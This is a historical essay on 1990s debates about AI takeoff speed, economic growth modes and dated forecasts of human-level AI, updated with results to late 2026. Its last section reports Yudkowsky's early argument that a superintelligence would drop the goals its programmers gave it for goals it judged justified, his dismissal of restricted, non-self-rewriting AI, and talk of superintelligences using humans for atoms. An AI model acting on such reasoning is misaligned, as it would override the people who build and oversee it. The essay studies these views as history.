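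They do not show that *r* is as high as two. After twenty doublings at *r* = 2, the next would need about a million times the effort of the first, and no industry has multiplied its engineers by a million. Sullivan's point partly supports Hanson, because the later engineers worked with computers about a million times faster than those the first engineers used, so a count of engineers understates how much thinking went into each chip.

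The calculation also leaves out physical work. If a chip factory takes at least six months to build, no doubling can take less than six months, and the calculation no longer produces infinite speeds. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had made the general point in his comment that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. But a doubling every six months would still be four times as fast as the two-year doubling the example starts from.

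### A jump in output or faster growth

Hanson also based an objection on the economics of growth. If everyone's thinking suddenly became twice as fast, some kinds of production would become cheaper and world output would jump, but the economy would then grow at its old rate from a higher level. Economists had found no simple relation between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speeds. Hanson allowed that a larger economy might grow faster, but that effect would have been present for thousands of years, so the historical trend already includes it.

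Yudkowsky replied on 10 September that a self-improving AI has a different equation. Progress usually depends on something outside the mind, such as evolution or technology, but the AI's progress depends on how far it has already come. He wrote this as *y*′ = P(*y*), where *y* is the AI's progress so far and *y*′ is its rate of increase.

This is a fair answer to the claim that one gain gives only one jump, but it leaves the speed open, because everything depends on P:

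- If P(*y*) is proportional to *y*, ability doubles at fixed intervals, like money at compound interest. This is the case *r* = 2.
- If it is proportional to *y*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and *y* becomes infinite on a definite date. This is *r* = 1.
- If it is proportional to the square root of *y*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and growth slows down.

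Yudkowsky did not claim to know P. He offered the equation only to show the flaws in other analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that an AI would not follow it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to measure. Hanson defined explosive growth as sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know or care about that. He expected specific events, above all a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. The next day, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* what such a multiple meant, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, because income reflects the ability to solve real problems. He also asked for precise definitions of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining".

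Yudkowsky referred Hanson to earlier posts for the definitions and gave one figure, predicting that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI with transhuman abilities in science and technology. Income would be a poor measure of an AI that its builders keep inside a laboratory. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, Hanson had proposed something that people could check.

### What history shows

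Yudkowsky had cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons as a sudden leap. On 10 September Hanson answered that the leaps in the historical record are in growth rates, not levels. The Cro-Magnons may have started to multiply faster than earlier humans, but their number did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history suggested faster growth in future, but nothing close to "AI gods in a few weeks". In the same post he argued that cultures do improve themselves, because they choose what adults teach the young. He also expected AIs to evolve much as animals do, since some designs would spread more than others.

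Yudkowsky replied that the Cro-Magnon example conflated two processes. In his account, evolution had sharply raised human intelligence, and that intelligence had then sped up the growth of culture or population, but intelligence had never raised intelligence. He also objected that a single AI is not evolving in the technical sense if it neither reproduces nor mutates at random.

A week later Yudkowsky declared all reasoning by analogy worthless, including the analogies that favoured a Singularity. Hanson had asked what could support Yudkowsky's theory if no analogy counted, and Yudkowsky answered that the valid reasons could be understood only with technical knowledge. Hanson said he had enough technical background and had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages. The closest thing to an analysis of speed he had found there was the story of the shrinking doubling time, which Yudkowsky soon disowned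 as a realistic scenario.

### Large insights and small ones

Hanson doubted that AI research advances through breakthroughs. If half a dozen big insights had produced most of the progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he concluded that the field consists of many small insights that take years to absorb. Lenat had reached the same conclusion after EURISKO. He believed researchers had already found most of the big gains, and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge, as he was doing with Cyc.

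Yudkowsky responded by writing most of the page. He described each of five AI systems in about a sentence. For example, he wrote that the idea of neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He said that general relativity also fits into two sentences, but that understanding them takes years. He wrote "Lenat's wrong" about Cyc and claimed that the project had failed at all its major goals.

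John Clark, another list member, asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would first have to hear why it should rise so much. But Clark had a point, because a person needs years to pick up thousands of small insights, and a much faster reader would need less time. Progress through many small steps should be smoother, though it could still be fast.

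Later AI partly supports both sides. Neural networks have become much more capable than Cyc, and the idea behind them can be stated in a sentence. But they reached this level only as researchers gave them far more data and computing power over decades. Networks also learn from large amounts of text something rather like the mass of small facts that Lenat wanted, except that nobody enters it by hand.

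### More's Surge

Max More thought that skeptics should question the assumptions about what would follow human-level AI, rather than human-level AI itself. He distinguished two: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that the world would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

Max More answered the first by pointing out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists have not raised it. A faster mind must still run experiments and wait for the results. People can also make up for one machine's speed by dividing a problem among many researchers. He expected large gains in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries. Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, shared this doubt and wrote that if we can now model the mind of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed will give us "a lot of very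 fast insects".

More's argument about dividing the work is weaker than the rest, because AIs could divide work too. He considered this case and thought that millions of superfast minds working together would bring some impressively fast improvements but no radical break. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* was largely a reply to this part of More's comment.

More's second argument was that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades but had only recently begun to become more productive, once they reorganised their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which AI would speed up the whole economy gradually.

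Yudkowsky's answer to this relied on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. In his view, a superintelligence could solve the remaining research problems and use existing laboratory equipment, such as a machine that produces proteins from DNA, to make the first self-copying device. It could then quickly make its own hardware. He said he had only a good amateur's grasp of the subject and relied on Drexler's claims about what was possible. More had allowed for the same exception, saying that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. Bostrom believed that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon.

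Much of the disagreement between More and Yudkowsky therefore depended on molecular nanotechnology, which neither of them worked on and which nobody has yet built in the form Drexler described. Without it, More's case for slow physical change is strong, although it has little bearing on what a superintelligence could do through software alone.

### Vinge's ranking and Goertzel's expectation

On 16 September Vinge sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some scenarios from most to least likely, remarking that it was foolish to bet:

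1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", in which the intelligence is spread over a network of many small processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are growing into a single global organism. Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff in the Metaman case.

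He thus considered both a sudden rise and no rise at all more likely than the gentle one. In his reply to More, Vinge explained the case for no rise with a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add a fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady improvement in software. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness" quantitatively.

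He suggested watching how developers built large systems. If they kept to deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Law. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought a Singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Developers moved toward such methods somewhat later than he guessed. They now train large neural networks on examples and cannot fully predict how the networks will behave.

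Goertzel, who was building an AI system, leaned towards a soft takeoff. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Goertzel seemed to be thinking of an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and still operates within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least convince him that it made sense to "overdesign" for a rapid takeoff.

That second argument applies even for someone who thinks a hard takeoff is unlikely. Safeguards designed for a sudden rise will usually still work in a slow one, but safeguards that depend on years of supervision fail if the rise takes a week. Extra safeguards take time to build, however, and a project that builds them may fall behind one that does not.

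### Hanson's growth modes

Despite his objections, Hanson thought growth might speed up sharply. In June 1998, he told the list that the world economy was doubling every 15 years, but that within the next 50 years or so it might switch to a doubling time of between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he first wrote during the September debate and revised in 2000, gives the method.

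Hanson began with estimates of world product, the market value of everything the world produces. Nobody recorded it for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population. Most people in poor societies live near subsistence, so twice the output means roughly twice as many people. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates and then had 54 data points over two million years.

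He then tried to fit curves to them. The best curve of continuously accelerating growth had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004. Three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, brought the error down to 1.7 per cent. To join an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y*, he used the formula

C(*x*, *y*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

The number *a* sets how abrupt the change is. At *a* = 1, the two outputs add together. A very large *a* gives a sudden switch to whichever mode is bigger, and an *a* near zero gives a very slow transition.

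| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | *a* for the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 (sharp) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 (gradual) |

The date for industry is late because the transition was gradual. According to the model, the world was still partway through it in 2000, so output was doubling about every 15 years instead of every six.

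The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another transition brought a similar jump, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, the economy would double about 23 times in a year, growing several millionfold. In a scenario Hanson sketched, people would first notice the transition in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

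The model is much less informative about dates. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the two modes before it, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions put it between 2067 and 2120. Hanson checked the method by fitting the model to data only up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the estimated date at which industry becomes dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

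Hanson had very few cases to generalise from. He had two past transitions, or three if the growth of animal brains is counted as an earlier mode, as he counted it. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century, and a few weeks later he called the forecast "fantastic and radical". In the abstract of a later version, he said that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days.

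At the end of the 1998 debate, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* that he had never denied that a Singularity would happen, only that its supporters had made a coherent case for it. He considered the growth record the strongest argument for one, and he suggested a possible mechanism. Growth is now limited by how fast the number of workers can rise, but uploads or AIs would remove this limit. Growth would then depend on how fast workers become more productive, which might mean how fast computers improve.

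An economy that doubles every two weeks is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to More's surge. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about who would grow. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that growth is social, with the whole world economy improving together rather than any single creature improving alone. Yudkowsky expected one program to overtake everyone else before they could react. Sandberg's comment supports Hanson. A project that draws on many fields needs specialists in all of them, so a small group will find it hard to get far ahead in everything. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. AI could change that estimate if one program can supply all the specialists, but figures for world output cannot show whether it will.

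### The argument since then

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where they argued mainly about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world. By then Hanson had combined his point about easy ideas with his growth modes. In an article that Econlib (2008) quotes, he wrote that growth tends to slow as innovators exhaust the easy ideas and to speed up as a larger economy explores more ideas. This is a weaker objection to explosive growth than his 1998 version, since it allows that either effect may be stronger.

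Later writers also made "slow" easier to measure. AI Impacts uses a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far outside modern experience. Hanson's next mode could count as slow or fast, depending on how smoothly it took over. His two estimates of *a* from past transitions are too different to help much in deciding which.

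The historical evidence remains disputed. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains that one can read the record as separate growth modes, as Hanson did, or as one continuous acceleration. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller says "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. Open Philanthropy notes that useful ideas may be getting harder to find, but also that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

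Measurements of AI research avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on guesses about prehistoric populations. Forethought's test is whether doubling the research effort more than doubles what the software can do. This is roughly the same as testing whether *r* is below two, because if each doubling takes less than twice the thinking of the last, twice the total thinking produces more than one further doubling. The threshold is lower when research also needs experiments that faster thinking does not speed up. If AIs that think twice as fast do research only 1.5 times as fast because they have to wait for experiments, growth runs away only when *r* is below 1.5.

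## When human-level AI was expected

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. With only a few years of that century left, the forecasters of the 1990s started from something they could measure, the speed of computers. Most of them used the same method:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a human brain performs.
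2. Find out how many a present-day computer performs, and how long that number takes to double.
3. Count the doublings still needed, and read off the year in which a computer matches the brain. This is the date of human-equivalent hardware.
4. Add time for people to work out the software.

The first three steps are simple arithmetic once somebody has chosen a figure for the brain. The last one was always a guess.

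### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, took his figure from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, counted about a million fibres in the optic nerve. Each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such report, so the retina's work comes to

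100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer about a thirtieth as powerful as that estimate. It played about as well as Kasparov, who could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov thinks, so the match shows little more than that Moravec's estimate isn't absurd.

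The step from retina to brain is also shaky. Moravec scaled up by volume, but in an earlier calculation, which he describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate. Moravec didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He therefore asked when a machine costing about $1,000 would match the brain. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that a $1,600 laptop of the time ran about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10^14 instructions a second would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or until about 2017 at one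 doubling a year and about 2025 at one every 18 months. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, with home computers matching the brain before 2030.

*Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the necessary hardware becomes affordable.

### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom wrote the first version of his forecast in December 1997, while at the London School of Economics. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's wiring:

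10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal.

The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom rounded to 10^17. This counts every signal at every synapse (a connection between two neurons) as useful work. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and repeat the same message.

The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Its speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower bound, and a little over seventeen times to reach the upper one. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024, with the earlier dates assuming a doubling every 12 months and the later dates every 18. He allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers could use such machines.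 He also wrote that Moore's Law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so both dates for the upper bound fall outside the period for which he trusted it.

His estimate for the software was "a wild guess" of fifteen years, or 2012, for neuroscientists to learn the basic principles of the brain well enough for others to use them in a computer. He was optimistic mainly because the cortex seems to rely on general learning methods more than on a separate inherited program for each skill, which would leave researchers much less to copy. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

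Bostrom was mostly right that capable machines would learn from examples, but he expected them to use a different method. Engineers in the 1990s trained neural networks with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Bostrom wrote that this method "doesn't scale well". Bostrom (1997) called the brain's Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, "perfectly scaleable". In a later revision he wrote only that it might scale better. Backpropagation scaled very well once engineers had enough data and computing power. A network trained with it won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, the year of Bostrom's guess, before neuroscientists had explained how the brain works.

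In a 2005 postscript to the paper, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. In another, in 2008, he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence "within the first third" of the century without meaning to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 per cent.

### Kurzweil and the size of the error

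Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and music synthesisers, brought the method to a much larger public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected computers to match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. In an interview for the website Edge, Kurzweil put the brain's processing power at 20 million billion calculations a second, or 2 × 10^16, which lies between Bostrom's two bounds. He counted a hundred trillion connections working at once, which implies about 200 calculations a second for each. He said a thousand dollars would buy that much computing in about twenty years, but acknowledged that the software was more controversial.

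In 2000, an interviewer suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought. Kurzweil replied that it would hardly matter, because an error of a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, a factor of a million seventeen years, and a factor of a billion twenty-six.

The arithmetic is correct if computers keep doubling in speed at a constant rate. Ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024, so a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by ten doublings. Kurzweil's figures imply a doubling about every ten and a half months. Slower rates give longer delays:

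| Brain needs more power by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay at 12 months each | Delay at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 30 years |
| 10 billion | 33 | 33 years | 50 years |

This explains how people who disagreed widely about the brain's computing power could agree roughly about the date. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his NASA essay with later notes, Vinge (1993) describes such a disagreement at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the two groups' dates would be only 35 years apart.

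But an error in the doubling time affects every doubling. Seventeen doublings take 17 years if each takes one year, and 34 years if each takes two. Kurzweil's reply therefore depended on computing continuing to grow without much of a slowdown, which nobody could measure in advance.

Two participants in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas doubted that anyone could rely on such a trend. Sandberg pointed out that Moore's Law depends partly on what the industry expects and what customers want. If the next generation of components came ten years late, manufacturers might slow down or turn to different kinds of machine, and the old trend would not simply resume. Chislenko compared relying on the trend to a calculation he had once done with his son, of when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

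Moravec answered predictions that the trend would soon end by pointing to the mid-1970s, when experienced engineers published many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further, and progress then sped up. He argued that research laboratories already had solutions, which manufacturers paid to develop once they needed them. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a stop, but progress can also slow gradually, as it later did for cheap machines.

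### Very fast insects

Chislenko's more serious objection was that faster hardware does not supply the software, which was the point of his remark about very fast insects. He argued that better minds need better design methods, and these must come from either human designers, who are slow, or artificial evolution. He thought evolving programs would be too slow for something like a spacecraft's control system, because each trial takes so long, and too risky for a nuclear power station.

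Moravec disagreed, citing the field's history. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at around one million instructions a second, because budgets shrank as fast as machines got cheaper. He compared that to the power of an insect's brain. Programs improved once computers got faster. At one million instructions a second, a vision program could follow a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached about 10 million, and learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples after computers passed 100 million. On this view, AI's poor record up to 1990 is weak evidence about its prospects.

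Moravec's examples show that a lack of computing power had been holding programmers back, but people also had to invent the programs that used it. He wrote that even in chess, with its simple rules and clear goal, progress had taken "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. Bostrom was more hopeful than Chislenko, and thought that researchers with adequate hardware might succeed within a few years. Vinge considered software the strongest argument against a Singularity, and expected so many false starts that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

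The method also leaves out the computing power needed for learning. A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second, the lower estimate, does about 6 × 10^22 in its first twenty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25, some three hundred times as many, to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Moravec partly foresaw that training would need more computing power, and suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own.

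### Vinge's window and Yudkowsky's dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the last thirty years. In 2003 he still considered the range reasonable. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose book *The Spike* popularised the Singularity, gave a later date in 1998, around 2050 or perhaps as early as 2020.

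Yudkowsky's dates changed considerably in two years. "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) estimates that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress. In 1998 he wrote that his own guess had been the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030, but that he wouldn't be surprised if it happened the next day. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date rather than a prediction. He added that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity when Lenat first ran EURISKO.

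Yudkowsky's boldest claim is in the September 1998 posts of Finney and colleagues. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could have an AI with transhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. With substantially less computing power he would need ten, and a large part of the existing internet would be enough. He did not claim that only he could do it. He thought humanity already had the resources for a Singularity and had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

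This reverses the reasoning of the 1996 essay. If the internet of 1998 was enough for human-level AI, nobody had to wait until 2035, and the date depended on when a capable team got the money. Yudkowsky's evidence was his confidence in his own half-finished design. He offered no intermediate results that others could use to judge whether such a project was on schedule. He never received funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so strictly speaking the claim was never tested.

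### The seven forecasters of 1995

In 1995 seven people from Extropian circles, including Drexler and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote about digital money, gave estimates for a list of future technologies. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduces a retrospective on these forecasts. Two questions concerned indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Uploading bears more directly on human-level AI, because an upload would think at the human level.

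Drexler came last when the forecasts were scored, according to a reader's comment on *how and why to read drexler on ai*. The comment says that he expected the world of 2026 to have complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients (people frozen after death) and a substantial part of its economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. Working assemblers would have made most of the other items much easier, so Drexler was effectively wrong about one technology, and the list is weak evidence about his judgement on other subjects. The commenter nevertheless used it as a reason to distrust his recent writing on AI.

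### The forecasts in late 2026

The table lists the dated forecasts and how they have turned out. It also includes a target and a conditional claim, because people often repeat them as if they were predictions.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open; depends on the definition |
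| Drexler, 1995 | Molecular assemblers and uploads | By 2026 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Human-equivalent computers | About 2035 | Too late for supercomputers on Bostrom's figures |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputer at 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputer at 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Right |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Enough neuroscience for the software | About 2012 | Wrong |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence ("the case for") | By 2033 | Open |
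| Moravec, 1998 | Home computer at 10^14 | Before 2030 | Right |
| Broderick, 1998 | Singularity | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Singularity (target) | 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Transhuman AI, given a Manhattan Project | Within five years | Never tested |
| Moravec, about 1999 | Robots begin to rival human intelligence | By 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer at 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 | Wrong |
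| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Depends on the test |

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to judge, although a modern chip's operations are not exactly the kind Moravec counted. Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower bound in 2005. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020. A graphics card that Nvidia launched at $1,999 in 2025 performs about 10^14, so home computers met Moravec's forecast a few years early. Kurzweil's forecast required two hundred times that speed at half the price by 2020. A $699 card from that year performed about 3 × 10^13 at standard precision, which is several hundred times too slow.

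Forecasters who were right about the hardware could still be wrong about what people would do with it. A supercomputer reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, but nothing resembling human-level AI followed for well over a decade. Kurzweil also has a poor record beyond hardware. In *futurist predictions*, Luu checked old forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and rated 7 per cent of Kurzweil's as accurate.

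The forecasts of human-level AI are much harder to score because they rarely specify a test. Kurzweil's comes closest because it names the Turing test, but even that has easy and hard versions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the test requires two-hour interviews.

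Current systems are also very uneven in their abilities. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports results from a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The best score in March had been about half a per cent. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have a system that can complete well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Vinge does not say in his essay whether a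 machine with this mixture of abilities would count as greater than human.

Forecasters still disagree by decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a more demanding question. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The rest seems to be disagreement about the pace of progress, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert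 is substantially underestimating that pace.

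## Whether a very intelligent machine would be good by default

If a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so, its builders only have to get it running. Otherwise they must work out beforehand what goals it should have, and find a way to make it keep them. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, who now warns that AI will kill everyone, thought a superintelligence would be good by default. Bostrom argued against this view on the Extropians list in 1998.

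### Yudkowsky's early argument

Yudkowsky's posts and web pages from 1996 to 1999 contain an argument with three premises:

1. Moral questions may have real answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. Humans do not know these answers, but a superintelligence could find them.
3. A superintelligence that found them would act on them, whatever goals its programmers had given it.

It follows that a superintelligence would do the right thing, provided there is a right thing to do.

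On 4 December, Yudkowsky (1998) presented the existence of objective morality as an assumption. Finney pointed out that a program could rank its possible actions in infinitely many ways, and asked what would single out one ranking as the moral one. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether objective morality existed, but hoped it did, much as he hoped there was an objective reality that made some opinions correct.

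He relied on a kind of wager instead of a proof. Let *p* be the probability that some things have objective value, and let *V* be the value of an action if they do. If nothing has objective value, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*.

The probability *p* that objective morality exists is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. Someone who gives objective morality a 1 per cent chance should therefore act like someone who is sure of it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that a superintelligence would find all goals worthless and stop. He didn't worry about this case, because it cancels out of the calculation.

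Yudkowsky's reason for the third premise was that "truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies". He argued that an AI that keeps rewriting itself will keep re-examining its goals. A well-justified goal will survive each review, but one that programmers merely inserted has nothing to support it and will not return once it fades. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, the justified goals are certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that "your posthumans will find their own goals", and claimed to have a formal result showing this.

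Yudkowsky had a "Prime Directive" for programmers: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI". His own design would start with all goals at zero value and look for something worth doing. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) contrasted this design with an otherwise identical AI whose programmers had told it to maximise joy and had exempted that goal from any need for justification. Damien Broderick had already objected to the directive in an exchange that Yudkowsky quoted in September 1998, asking how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky thought it would be suicidal to conclude from this that programmers might as well put in whatever goals they liked.

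### Build it quickly

If a superintelligence can find out what matters and humans cannot, the most useful thing humans can do is build one. In November 1996 Yudkowsky gave his "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A month later he assured the list that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off", using Vinge's fictional name for superintelligent beings. He added that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers used people for spare atoms. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors".

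Yudkowsky said that the argument alone didn't require haste, because the moral truth would still be there in a thousand years. He wanted to hurry for a practical reason, which was that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to destroy itself first. He also mentioned that 150,000 people die every day. On 7 December, Yudkowsky (1998) named self-copying nanotechnology as the danger he most wanted to beat.

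Yudkowsky was answering Billy Brown, who had asked why anyone should build a self-improving AI. Brown proposed a safer tool that would pursue one goal and then stop, have no model of itself, and be able to write other programs but not rewrite itself while running. Yudkowsky replied that these restrictions would remove what made an AI useful. He said EURISKO would "collapse in a heap" if it could not watch and improve its own heuristics. He ended by asking whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs, and said he would trust an AI over anyone on his own short list, including himself.

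By 1998, though, Yudkowsky no longer took "good" to mean good for humans. *Singularity Analysis* asks whether superintelligences will need atoms for anything and whether they will value humans. If they need atoms and don't value humans, "we're dead". Yudkowsky said he had seen excellent arguments on both sides of these questions and didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. In response to this attitude, Paul Hughes, another list member, said he had no interest in a Singularity that ended his own existence and would reject "logic" if it required one.

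### Subjective goals and known moral truths

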